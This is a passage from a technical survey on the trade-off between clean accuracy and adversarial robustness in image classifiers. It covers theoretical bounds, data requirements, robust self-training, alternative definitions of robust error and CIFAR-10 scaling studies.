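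Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible input. An unchanged input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from every other. After a perturbation smaller than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so it is still classified correctly, and standard and robust error are both zero. They concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic but results from current training methods.

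The theorem is sound, but it requires all possible inputs from different classes to be separated, and the measurements cover only finite samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that close pairs, if they exist, must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should be possible on those sets at least.

A sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that distribution is both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust. If 50,000 inputs are drawn with the values used above, the closest pair with different labels is, by a short calculation, more than 4 apart, over thirty times the 2ε of 0.12. The distance is so large because two inputs almost always differ a great deal in at least one of their 10,000 noisy features. Large ℓ∞ distances between sampled images therefore can't rule out a trade-off in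 the underlying distribution.

Yang and colleagues also object that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues needs a budget of at least twice the separation *r*, while real budgets are far smaller. But *r* in the theorem is η, the mean of a weak feature, while *r* in the datasets is half the distance between the closest sampled images. The theorem's budget is large compared with η but tiny compared with the distance between samples.

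### Lower bounds from optimal transport

Distances between the closest images show whether any conflict exists in a sample. To find how much error the conflicts force, Bhagoji and colleagues used optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution to another at the lowest cost. For two equally likely classes, matching an image from one class with an image from the other costs 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise. If *C* is the lowest possible average cost, then

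$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \frac{1 - C}{2}$$

In the example with alternating intervals, every point has a partner at cost 0, so *C* is 0 and the lowest robust error is 1/2. For a sample of images, a computer can find the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. If there are 2,000 images per class and 100 such pairs, any classifier gets at least 100 of the 4,000 images wrong under attack, so its robust error on the sample is at least 2.5%.

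Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to two CIFAR-10 classes with 2,000 training images each. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the lower bound on error was zero up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Existing defences were known to be robust only up to 0.1.

The calculation is harder for more than two classes, because three or more images can conflict at once. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, calculated the lowest possible error under ℓ2 attacks exactly for three classes and bounded it for ten. For planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, they compared this minimum with the error of a network trained by TRADES, a robust training method from Zhang and colleagues. At an attack budget where the minimum was close to 0, the network's error was about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for guessing among three equally common classes.

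On all ten classes, the best models with proofs of robustness had errors of 0.6 at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 0.8 at 2, while the lower bound on error was 0 at both. Conflicts among three or four images hardly affected the bounds at small budgets. In *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) likewise found that they could leave out conflicts among many classes with little effect on the bound, which makes the calculation feasible on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

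These bounds all apply to the error rate, but networks are usually trained on cross-entropy, which also penalises low confidence in the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the method to cross-entropy and obtains tighter bounds for it. The extension helps in judging how far a training run is from the best possible robust loss, but it does not change the conclusion about errors.

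Such a bound, when calculated from a sample, has the same weakness as the distance measurements. It applies to the best classifier for those particular images, which may rely on chance features of the sample, so it tends to be lower than the bound for the whole distribution. A sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would also give a bound of zero. A bound for the whole distribution requires assumptions about the distribution's shape, such as the high-dimensional geometry that *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses to derive explicit bounds.

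Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reached the opposite conclusion by estimating the distribution. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest standard error that any classifier can achieve when some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. Spreading each image evenly over its permitted perturbations makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error. This higher Bayes error is a lower bound on robust error, because an attacker could always choose a perturbation at random. For CIFAR-10, they estimate that certified robust accuracy, the share of images with a proof of robustness, cannot exceed 67.49%. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%.

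Their limit is hard to reconcile with measured robust accuracy. The most robust of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Unless the limit refers to a larger budget, either AutoAttack misses harmful perturbations for at least 8 of every 100 test images or the estimate is too pessimistic. An overly pessimistic estimate seems the most likely explanation, since nobody knows the true distribution of photographs and the limit has to be estimated from the available images.

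### A classifier that exists but is out of reach

Human vision is another reason to think that accurate and robust classifiers exist. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats it as proof, since people supply the labels and are unaffected by small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had already questioned this argument because people make more mistakes than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that good robust accuracy is possible, but not that a robust classifier can match the clean accuracy of an undefended network.

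Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves that, for any training set size, there are distributions on which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but one that is both accurate and robust cannot be learned from that many examples. Computation can also be an obstacle. Bhagoji and colleagues cite work by Bubeck and others on tasks for which no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn a robust classifier. The trade-off could therefore persist in practice despite Yang and colleagues' existence proof, although these results too concern specially constructed tasks.

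In experiments by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of the unchanged training images, and about 93% under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%, so the network fell short mostly on new images, as in the 2019 CIFAR-10 example.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, improved both clean and robust accuracy in some cases. Added to TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. A model that can improve on both measures has not reached a limit set by the data. But the best clean accuracy of any robust model in these CIFAR-10 experiments was still more than 7 points below that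 of ordinary training, and the experiments cannot show how much of that gap better training could close.

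## Limited training data and the bias of the learning method

The failure of adversarially trained networks on new images suggests another reason they lose clean accuracy. Many classifiers fit the same limited training set, and even if one of them is both accurate and robust, the learning method may produce a worse one.

### How many more examples robust learning needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning on the same simple distribution. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the input has *d* features, normally distributed around *y*θ with standard deviation σ. The vector θ has length √*d*, so a typical feature has a mean of magnitude about 1. Since σ can be as large as a constant times *d* to the power 1/4, the input can have many features that are each very noisy.

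One labelled example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%. The classifier multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as its weights. A robust error of 1% under an ℓ∞ budget ε takes far more examples once *d* is large. For budgets that are not tiny but at most 1/4, the number *n* required lies between

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \quad\text{and}\quad c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

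where *c* and *c′* are constants. The lower limit holds for every learning method, however clever.

Suppose *d* = 10,000, every mean is 1 and σ is 5. A short calculation shows that the classifier learned from one example mislabels roughly 1 new input in 20,000, but an attacker with ε = 0.25 can make it mislabel about half of new inputs. Its weights are mostly noise, which largely cancels out on unchanged inputs, but the attacker can exploit every weight. Averaging four examples halves the noise and brings the robust error below 0.1%.

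The proof of the lower bound uses the learner's best guess of θ. With few examples, every entry of that guess is close to zero. If all entries are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the training data, so no classifier learned from that data can do better than chance.

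The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and it can learn from a single example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

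In experiments on SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy. This helps explain why robust error is so high on small datasets. But it doesn't explain why adversarial training raises standard error, since ordinary training reached a low standard error on the same images.

### How correct extra data can raise standard error

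Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found a mechanism for that rise in linear regression. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs, *y* = *x*ᵀθ\*, with no noise. Every perturbation leaves the true target unchanged, so the true weights θ\* have zero standard error and zero robust error. Standard error here means the average squared error on unchanged inputs:

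$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The matrix Σ records how much the inputs vary in each direction. An error in a weight costs more if its input varies more.

There are fewer training points than weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The learning method selects the set with the smallest Euclidean length, as gradient descent does in linear regression when it starts from zero. Such a preference among solutions that fit equally well is called an inductive bias. Robust training adds perturbed copies of the training points, with correct targets, and the method again selects the shortest set of weights that fits both the original and perturbed points.

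A linear model has three inputs with true weights (1, 0, 1) and a single training point, (0, 0, 1), whose target is 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this point is (0, 0, 1), which gets the third weight right and sets the two that the point does not constrain to zero. Fitting the perturbed point (1, 1, 0) as well, whose target is also 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the shortest choice is (0.5, 0.5). This moves the first weight towards its true value of 1 but the second away from its true value of 0.

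If the first two inputs have variances 1 and 10, the standard error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. If both variances are 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. For these true weights, the extra point raises the standard error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first.

The general result splits the initial mistake in the weights into two parts, θ\* − θ_std = *v* + *w*, where θ_std is the estimate from the original training data. The extra data correct *v* and leave *w*. If θ_aug is the estimate after adding the extra data, then

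$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta_{\text{std}}) - L_{\text{std}}(\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The term *v*ᵀΣ*v* is the benefit of the correction and is never negative. The term 2*w*ᵀΣ*v* measures how the correction interacts with the remaining mistakes. In the example, leaving out the third weight, *v* = (0.5, 0.5) and *w* = (0.5, −0.5). Before the extra point was added, the second weight was correct by luck because *v* and *w* cancelled there. Removing only *v* leaves an error of −0.5 in that weight. With variances 1 and 10, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the standard error rises by 1.75.

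Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions, each of which guarantees that the extra data do no harm:

- The inputs vary equally in all directions, so that Σ is the identity matrix. The length that the learner minimises then matches the way standard error weighs mistakes.
- The original and extra points together span the whole input space, which determines every weight exactly.
- There is one extra point, and it is an eigenvector of Σ. In the example, (1, 0, 0) would reveal the first weight without disturbing the second.

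They also proved that standard error can rise a lot only if the true weight vector is considerably longer than the ordinary estimate, meaning that the true function is more complex than the one ordinary training finds. They illustrate this with a staircase. The inputs are mostly whole numbers, the target equals the input, and shifting the input slightly leaves the target unchanged. Ordinary training on a few points draws a straight line, which is right for almost all inputs. Adding shifted points to the training data forces the curve to be flat around each training point, and the curve can continue in the wrong direction beyond the last one.

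### The effect of training-set size on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

If missing information causes the problem, more labelled data should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 and on subsets down to a fortieth of its size. The gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest the gap could disappear with unlimited data.

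The experiment supports this claim only for small perturbations. The network, a WideResNet-40-2, was too small to fit the training images under larger attacks, so the budgets were far below the usual 8/255. On the full dataset, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.63% to 94.15% at a budget of 1/255 and to 92.69% at 2/255, averaged over two runs. The gap shrank as the training set grew to 50,000 images, but it could level off above zero with more data.

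The shrinking gap is nearly the opposite of what Tsipras and colleagues found on MNIST, where adversarial training helped with small training sets but began to hurt as the training set grew. They saw less of this benefit on CIFAR-10. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training helps on small subsets of MNIST, but in their runs it never became harmful with more data. They attribute the difference to an initialisation that made their training work better.

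The staircase example helps explain why the datasets behave differently. When Raghunathan and colleagues gave every step the same height, the robust function became a flat line, the simplest possible function, and robust training reduced standard error at every sample size. Robustness may likewise require little extra complexity for handwritten digits and much more for photographs.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. On the full MNIST training set, the networks of Tsipras and colleagues had 99.31% clean accuracy without a defence, 99.36% after training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and 97.37% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images lowered clean accuracy by 2.07 points for Tsipras and colleagues and by 1.94 points for Raghunathan and colleagues. The two groups therefore measured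 similar losses on the full dataset, although they describe the trend differently.

### When more data makes the robust model less accurate

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, analysed how the attack budget ε determines whether more data helps. Their classes are again normally distributed, with mean μ or −μ for each feature. The loss is linear, −*y*⟨*w*, *x*⟩, and each weight must lie between −*W* and *W*. For each feature, the learner computes *u*, the average of *y* times the feature over the training set. An attack effectively reduces |*u*| by ε, so robust training should use the feature only if |*u*| > ε.

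When ε is greater than μ, unlimited data would show that the feature is not worth using under attack. With few examples, *u* sometimes exceeds ε by chance, and the robust model keeps a feature that helps on unchanged inputs. As the training set grows, *u* settles near μ and the model drops the feature, so its loss on unchanged inputs rises. When ε is well below μ, more data improves the model.

Min and colleagues also claim that when ε is slightly below μ, more data first helps, then hurts, then helps again. For the linear loss, this claim depends on a mistaken formula from related work by some of the same researchers. The formula sets the robust weight to *W* · sign(*u* − ε · sign(*u*)). For *u* = 0.5 and ε = 1, it gives −*W*, which has a robust loss of 1.5*W*, although a weight of zero has a robust loss of 0. With the correct weight, more data always helps in this model if ε is below μ,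 but it still hurts if ε is above μ. The three-stage pattern may still occur with other losses, since it also appeared when Min and colleagues counted errors in one-dimensional simulations.

The related work, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, concerns the difference in clean loss between robust and ordinary training. Correcting the formula halves this gap but doesn't change its shape. If ε exceeds μ, the gap keeps growing towards a positive limit. If ε is smaller, the gap grows at first and then shrinks to zero. With equal means μ and standard deviations σ, it grows at least until the number of examples reaches

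$$n = 2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2 \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon/\mu}$$

provided that ε is more than about half of μ. For features with a mean of 0.03, a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.027, the gap widens until there are at least 5,100 examples.

This result helps reconcile the conflicting experiments. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the budget is twice the mean of each weak feature, so more data makes a robust learner stop using those features, and the loss of accuracy is permanent. In the regression model of Raghunathan and colleagues, the perturbations never change the target, and enough data determines every weight. A photograph probably contains some features that the attacker can overwhelm and others that it can't. More images would then reduce the loss of accuracy due to poor estimates, but not the loss due to giving up fragile features. But networks don't use this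 linear loss function, so the formula cannot predict where the turning point lies for CIFAR-10.

### Robust self-training

In the regression model, the harm arises because the learning method chooses the weights with the smallest norm, while standard error depends on a different measure of distance. Choosing among the robust solutions by that measure instead fixes the problem. This requires Σ, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone.

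Robust self-training does this indirectly. Carmon and others proposed it in 2019 to improve robust accuracy. An ordinary model, trained on the labelled data, labels a large set of unlabelled inputs. A second model then trains on both sets, with one loss for matching the labels on unchanged inputs and another for perturbed inputs. The ordinary model's labels keep the second model's predictions close to its own across the whole input distribution, not only at the few labelled points.

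Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never raises standard error above that of the ordinary model. Its robust error also equals its standard error, and robust error can never be lower than standard error. In the proof, the weights that fit the labelled data and give the same output before and after every perturbation form a flat set, such as a line or plane, that contains the true weights. Robust self-training projects the ordinary estimate onto this set by picking the closest member, with distance measured by Σ. This projection never increases the distance to any member of the set, including the true weights, and the squared distance to the true weights is the standard error.

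In the numerical example with variances 1 and 10, the first two weights must sum to 1 and the third must equal 1. The table adds robust errors for normally distributed inputs and an attacker who can add or subtract (1, 1, −1).

| Method | First two weights (true values 1 and 0) | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Shortest weights that fit the perturbed point | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
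| Robust self-training | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Fitting the perturbed point lowers robust error but raises standard error, as adversarial training does on photographs. Robust self-training lowers both errors. It accounts for the greater variation in the second input, so it makes most of the necessary change in the first weight.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images from the Tiny Images dataset. The table shows their results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by PGD.

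| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images to adversarial training, raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. Unlabelled images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the fair baseline for robust self-training is the higher figure. Against that baseline, robust self-training loses 4.6 points of clean accuracy, about two fifths less than the 7.9 points lost without unlabelled images.

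At small perturbation budgets, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training (95.58% at 1/255 and 95.15% at 2/255, against 94.63%). The ordinary network was trained without unlabelled images, which could account for the difference.

The labels from the ordinary model are essential. A method that used unlabelled images only to train the network to give the same answer before and after a perturbation reached 56.5% robust accuracy but 83.2% clean accuracy. The theorem does not fully apply to CIFAR-10, where some of the ordinary model's labels are wrong, the supply of images is finite and the network is not linear. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data would remove the whole loss in accuracy.

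### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory extends parts of this account beyond linear regression, though mostly in simplified models. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies adversarial logistic regression, in which a linear classifier is trained under ℓ∞ attacks. It proves that gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest margin after the worst perturbation. This holds for any constant step size, whereas earlier work had proved it only for extremely small steps. A classifier with the largest margin on the perturbed training data need not be the most accurate on new, unchanged inputs, so the mismatch found in linear regression could also arise here.

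For neural networks, *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) proposes a more specific bias. In its model, each class has two characteristic features. Most images show both, but some show only one, so a network that has learned one feature needs the other only for images that lack the first. According to its analysis, adversarial training is more likely than ordinary training to miss some of these features. The resulting network would misclassify unchanged images that show only the missing feature, even though a network that uses both could classify them correctly.

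Other work studies how adversarial training overfits. *Does Order Matter* (2026) recounts that continued training can keep lowering the robust loss on training images while robust performance on test images gets worse. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Fu and Wang of a similar decline in very wide networks, using an approximation that makes their training mathematically tractable. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces this overfitting to particular training examples. In its model, adversarial training generalises well if the network can learn every example from a shared feature. If a few examples have no learnable feature, the network memorises their noise and eventually loses robustness on new inputs. The quality of additional data may therefore matter as much as the quantity. These results explain high robust error better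 than lost clean accuracy.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, support the view that the loss of accuracy can be small when the classifier is flexible enough. They consider two classes and allow any decision boundary. For a small budget ε, the best robust boundary lies within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within a distance proportional to √ε if it has corners. The result also holds for finite training sets, but the number of examples must grow like (1/ε) to the power *Cd*, where *C* is between 3/2 and 3. For a CIFAR image, with *d* = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so far fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem does not show that 50,000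 are.

Unlimited data does not always remove the loss of standard accuracy either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify a new input from labelled examples supplied with it. Even with infinitely many training tasks and examples, adversarial training raises standard error by a fixed amount for any positive budget, except when the classes differ along only one dimension. This happens because the best direction for robust error is not the best one for standard error, as in the Gaussian formula of Bhagoji and colleagues. Limited data can therefore add to a trade-off that the distribution already creates, and the CIFAR-10 experiments do not separate the two effects.

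## Perturbations large enough to change what the image shows

The usual definition of robust error assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. If an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog, a model that answers "dog" still counts as wrong. Part of the trade-off could therefore come from the definition, which counts some correct answers near the boundary between two classes as errors.

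### A definition that lets the label change

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, compare the classifier *f* with a reference classifier *g*, such as human vision. A perturbation counts against *f* only if *g* gives the same label before and after it. For two classes, their adversarial risk is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \Pr\big(f(x)=g(x), \text{ but } f(x+\delta)\neq g(x) \text{ for some } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \text{ with } g(x+\delta)=g(x)\big)$$

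This is the boundary error with the reference label in place of *y* and one extra condition on δ. Training minimises *R*_std + λ*R*_adv, where λ is the weight given to robustness.

Suggala and colleagues prove that if *g* is Bayes optimal, meaning that no classifier has a lower standard error, then every classifier that minimises the sum is Bayes optimal too, whatever the value of λ. Robustness therefore requires no loss of accuracy. A classifier that always agrees with *g* cannot be wrong after a perturbation that does not change *g*'s label, so its adversarial risk is zero. Its standard error is also the lowest possible, so any less accurate classifier has a larger sum. In the example with alternating intervals, the classifier that outputs each interval's label has a robust error of 1 under the usual definition, but its adversarial risk is 0.

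The theorem assumes that the learner knows the whole distribution and can choose any function. It also assumes that the reference is Bayes optimal, which is the most doubtful assumption. Suggala and colleagues defend it by pointing out that people often supply the labels. But if networks use reliable patterns that people ignore, as Tsipras and colleagues suspected, human vision is not Bayes optimal. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off then returns, because one term favours the most accurate classifier and the other favours *g*. In the model with one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones, the theorem removes the trade-off only if the reference relies on the weak features and not on *x*₁ alone.

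Even the usual definition produces no trade-off if some Bayes optimal classifier never changes its label within ε of any possible input. Suggala and colleagues call this the margin condition. If no Bayes optimal classifier meets it, the classifier that best balances the two errors has a higher standard error when λ is large enough. They tested this with inputs from two squares, each at a distance of 1 from the line midway between them, and labels that were right 70% of the time. Linear classifiers kept the lowest possible standard error, 30%, for ε up to 1, but their standard error could rise for larger ε when λ was large.

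For photographs, it matters whether the budget exceeds this margin. Yang and colleagues measured the separation between dataset images, but that cannot settle the question, because an attacker can create images that appear in no dataset. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif and others which suggests that CIFAR-10 fails the margin condition for ℓ∞ perturbations above 0.1, or about 25/255, but they leave open whether the condition holds at the usual budgets.

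Adversarial training can still be necessary under the revised definition. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose standard error is within 2 percentage points of the minimum but whose adversarial risk is at least 95%. It fails under attack because it puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features.

### Matching probabilities instead of labels

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, locate the problem in the training loss. Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the true probability of each label for image *x*, and *q*(*y*|*x*) the model's estimate. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The usual robust loss and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), are

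$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big) \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)$$

where *x′* ranges over the allowed perturbations of *x*. Suppose a picture shows a cat with probability 0.9 and a slightly altered copy does so with probability 0.7. The usual loss asks for 0.9 on both, so it penalises a model that reports the true probabilities. Under SCORE, the true probabilities have zero loss, and they also minimise the ordinary loss.

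Nobody knows the true probabilities for perturbed photographs, so SCORE cannot be computed directly. Pang and colleagues replace KL divergence with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which gives

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

The constant *C* is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual loss helps at first because it lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once the usual loss falls below *C*, lowering it further raises the lower bound on SCORE, because the model is then smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues suggest that this contributes to overfitting in adversarial training. In a one-dimensional example, SCORE began to rise when the usual loss reached *C*, about 0.12.

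Plain distances trained poorly, so Pang and colleagues used squared error in their main experiments. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, squared error with a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.14% to 49.57%. With a million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for an earlier recipe. But they also used a low weight for robustness in TRADES. With squared error, cutting that weight from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60%, so squared error itself may account for only a small part of the WideResNet's gain in clean accuracy.

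Pang and colleagues keep the usual robust error for testing because they assume that the most likely label never changes within the perturbation budget. This assumption amounts to the margin condition of Suggala and colleagues. The proposal by Pang and colleagues therefore corrects the confidence a model should learn, but does not address test images that an attack has moved into another class.

### The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

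Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined how often that happens, after first estimating how far larger training runs could raise robust accuracy. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They repeated this with seven generator settings of different quality, as measured by FID, a score that falls as generated images become statistically closer to real ones. To the results they fitted

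$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *L* is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked images, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. *B* and *E* depend on image quality. For perfect generated images, α is 0.24 and β is 0.23, so doubling both the network and the dataset reduces the first two terms by only about 15%. *E* is 0.48, and no amount of scaling removes it.

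A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. It converts a loss of 0.48 to 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%, but this prediction depends on the choice of formula. An alternative formula, which also fits the poorest generated images, gives *E* = 0.52, which converts to 86.8%. With images from the best generator in the study, the first formula implies a limit of about 84%. All these limits are extrapolated well beyond the measured results.

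The fits also showed that earlier record models were too large for the number of images they trained on. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same amount of training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, on 500 million samples. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, the latter about 3 points above the previous record. They estimate that training a model to human-level robustness in this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as this model needed.

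### What people saw in the attacked images

The best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it mislabelled even without an attack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unattacked versions.

On average, the people identified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 identified 44%. If people would also correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The study interprets this agreement as evidence that the attacks themselves cause the plateau. But the attacks don't account for all of the human error, because the three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images without any attack.

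Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. A single correct answer with less confidence was not enough, because it could be a lucky guess. The other 727 images were invalid. The researchers called 39% of these deceptive, meaning that the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object.

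Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273, of which the model labels 7,371 correctly, so its robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images account for only 28% of the model's robust errors. The other 1,902 errors are on images that the raters could still recognise.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

- All three human raters belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people find some of them hard to recognise anyway.
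- The attack targeted the model, not the raters. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness.
- Nobody rated the 7,371 images that the model got right. Some may also have changed class, in which case the model's "correct" answer was really a mistake. If 300 of them were invalid, removing those as well would reduce the score from 79.49% to 78.8%.
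- AutoAttack produces different images for each model, so the 727 exclusions cannot be reused to score another one.

Invalid test images make robust accuracy look too low, but they cannot affect standard error. Invalid images could explain lost clean accuracy only if they occurred in training. Bartoldson and colleagues give one example in which the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog while the label stayed "horse". Training on many such images could plausibly blur the boundary between the two classes, but one example is not enough to tell how often the attack produces them or how much clean accuracy is lost as a result.

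### Models that ignore real changes

A model can also err by keeping its answer after a perturbation changes what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study small perturbations that change the label people give but not the label the model gives. Standard robustness tests count the model's answer to such an image as correct.

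Pixel distance does not reliably match changes in meaning. Suppose the smallest change that turns an image of a 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, while another change of size 0.4 leaves it clearly a 3. A model that is robust only up to 0.3 may fail on the second altered image. A model that is robust up to 0.4 must call the first a 3, although people see a 5. No single perturbation budget avoids both mistakes. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid them, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task.

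They tested this on MNIST by moving 100 digits towards similar-looking digits of other classes. Forty people then classified the resulting images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21 of the 100 images. At a budget of 0.4, that number rose to 37. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at a budget of 0.4, the success rate was 88%.

An undefended network matched the new human label on 33% of the digits that had changed class at 0.3, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched it on none. The sample is small, but when Tramèr and colleagues varied the training budget from 0 to 0.4, they also found that networks trained at larger budgets matched human labels less often. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 matched them less often than an undefended network.

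A mathematical proof of robustness does not prevent a model from keeping the original label after a perturbation has changed what the image shows. One model was proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where that label no longer fits the image.

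Excessive invariance does not necessarily raise standard error, because the test set may contain no images that expose it. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so a network can rely on simple cues that work for these images but not for digits in general. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks' labels match people's more often, though networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

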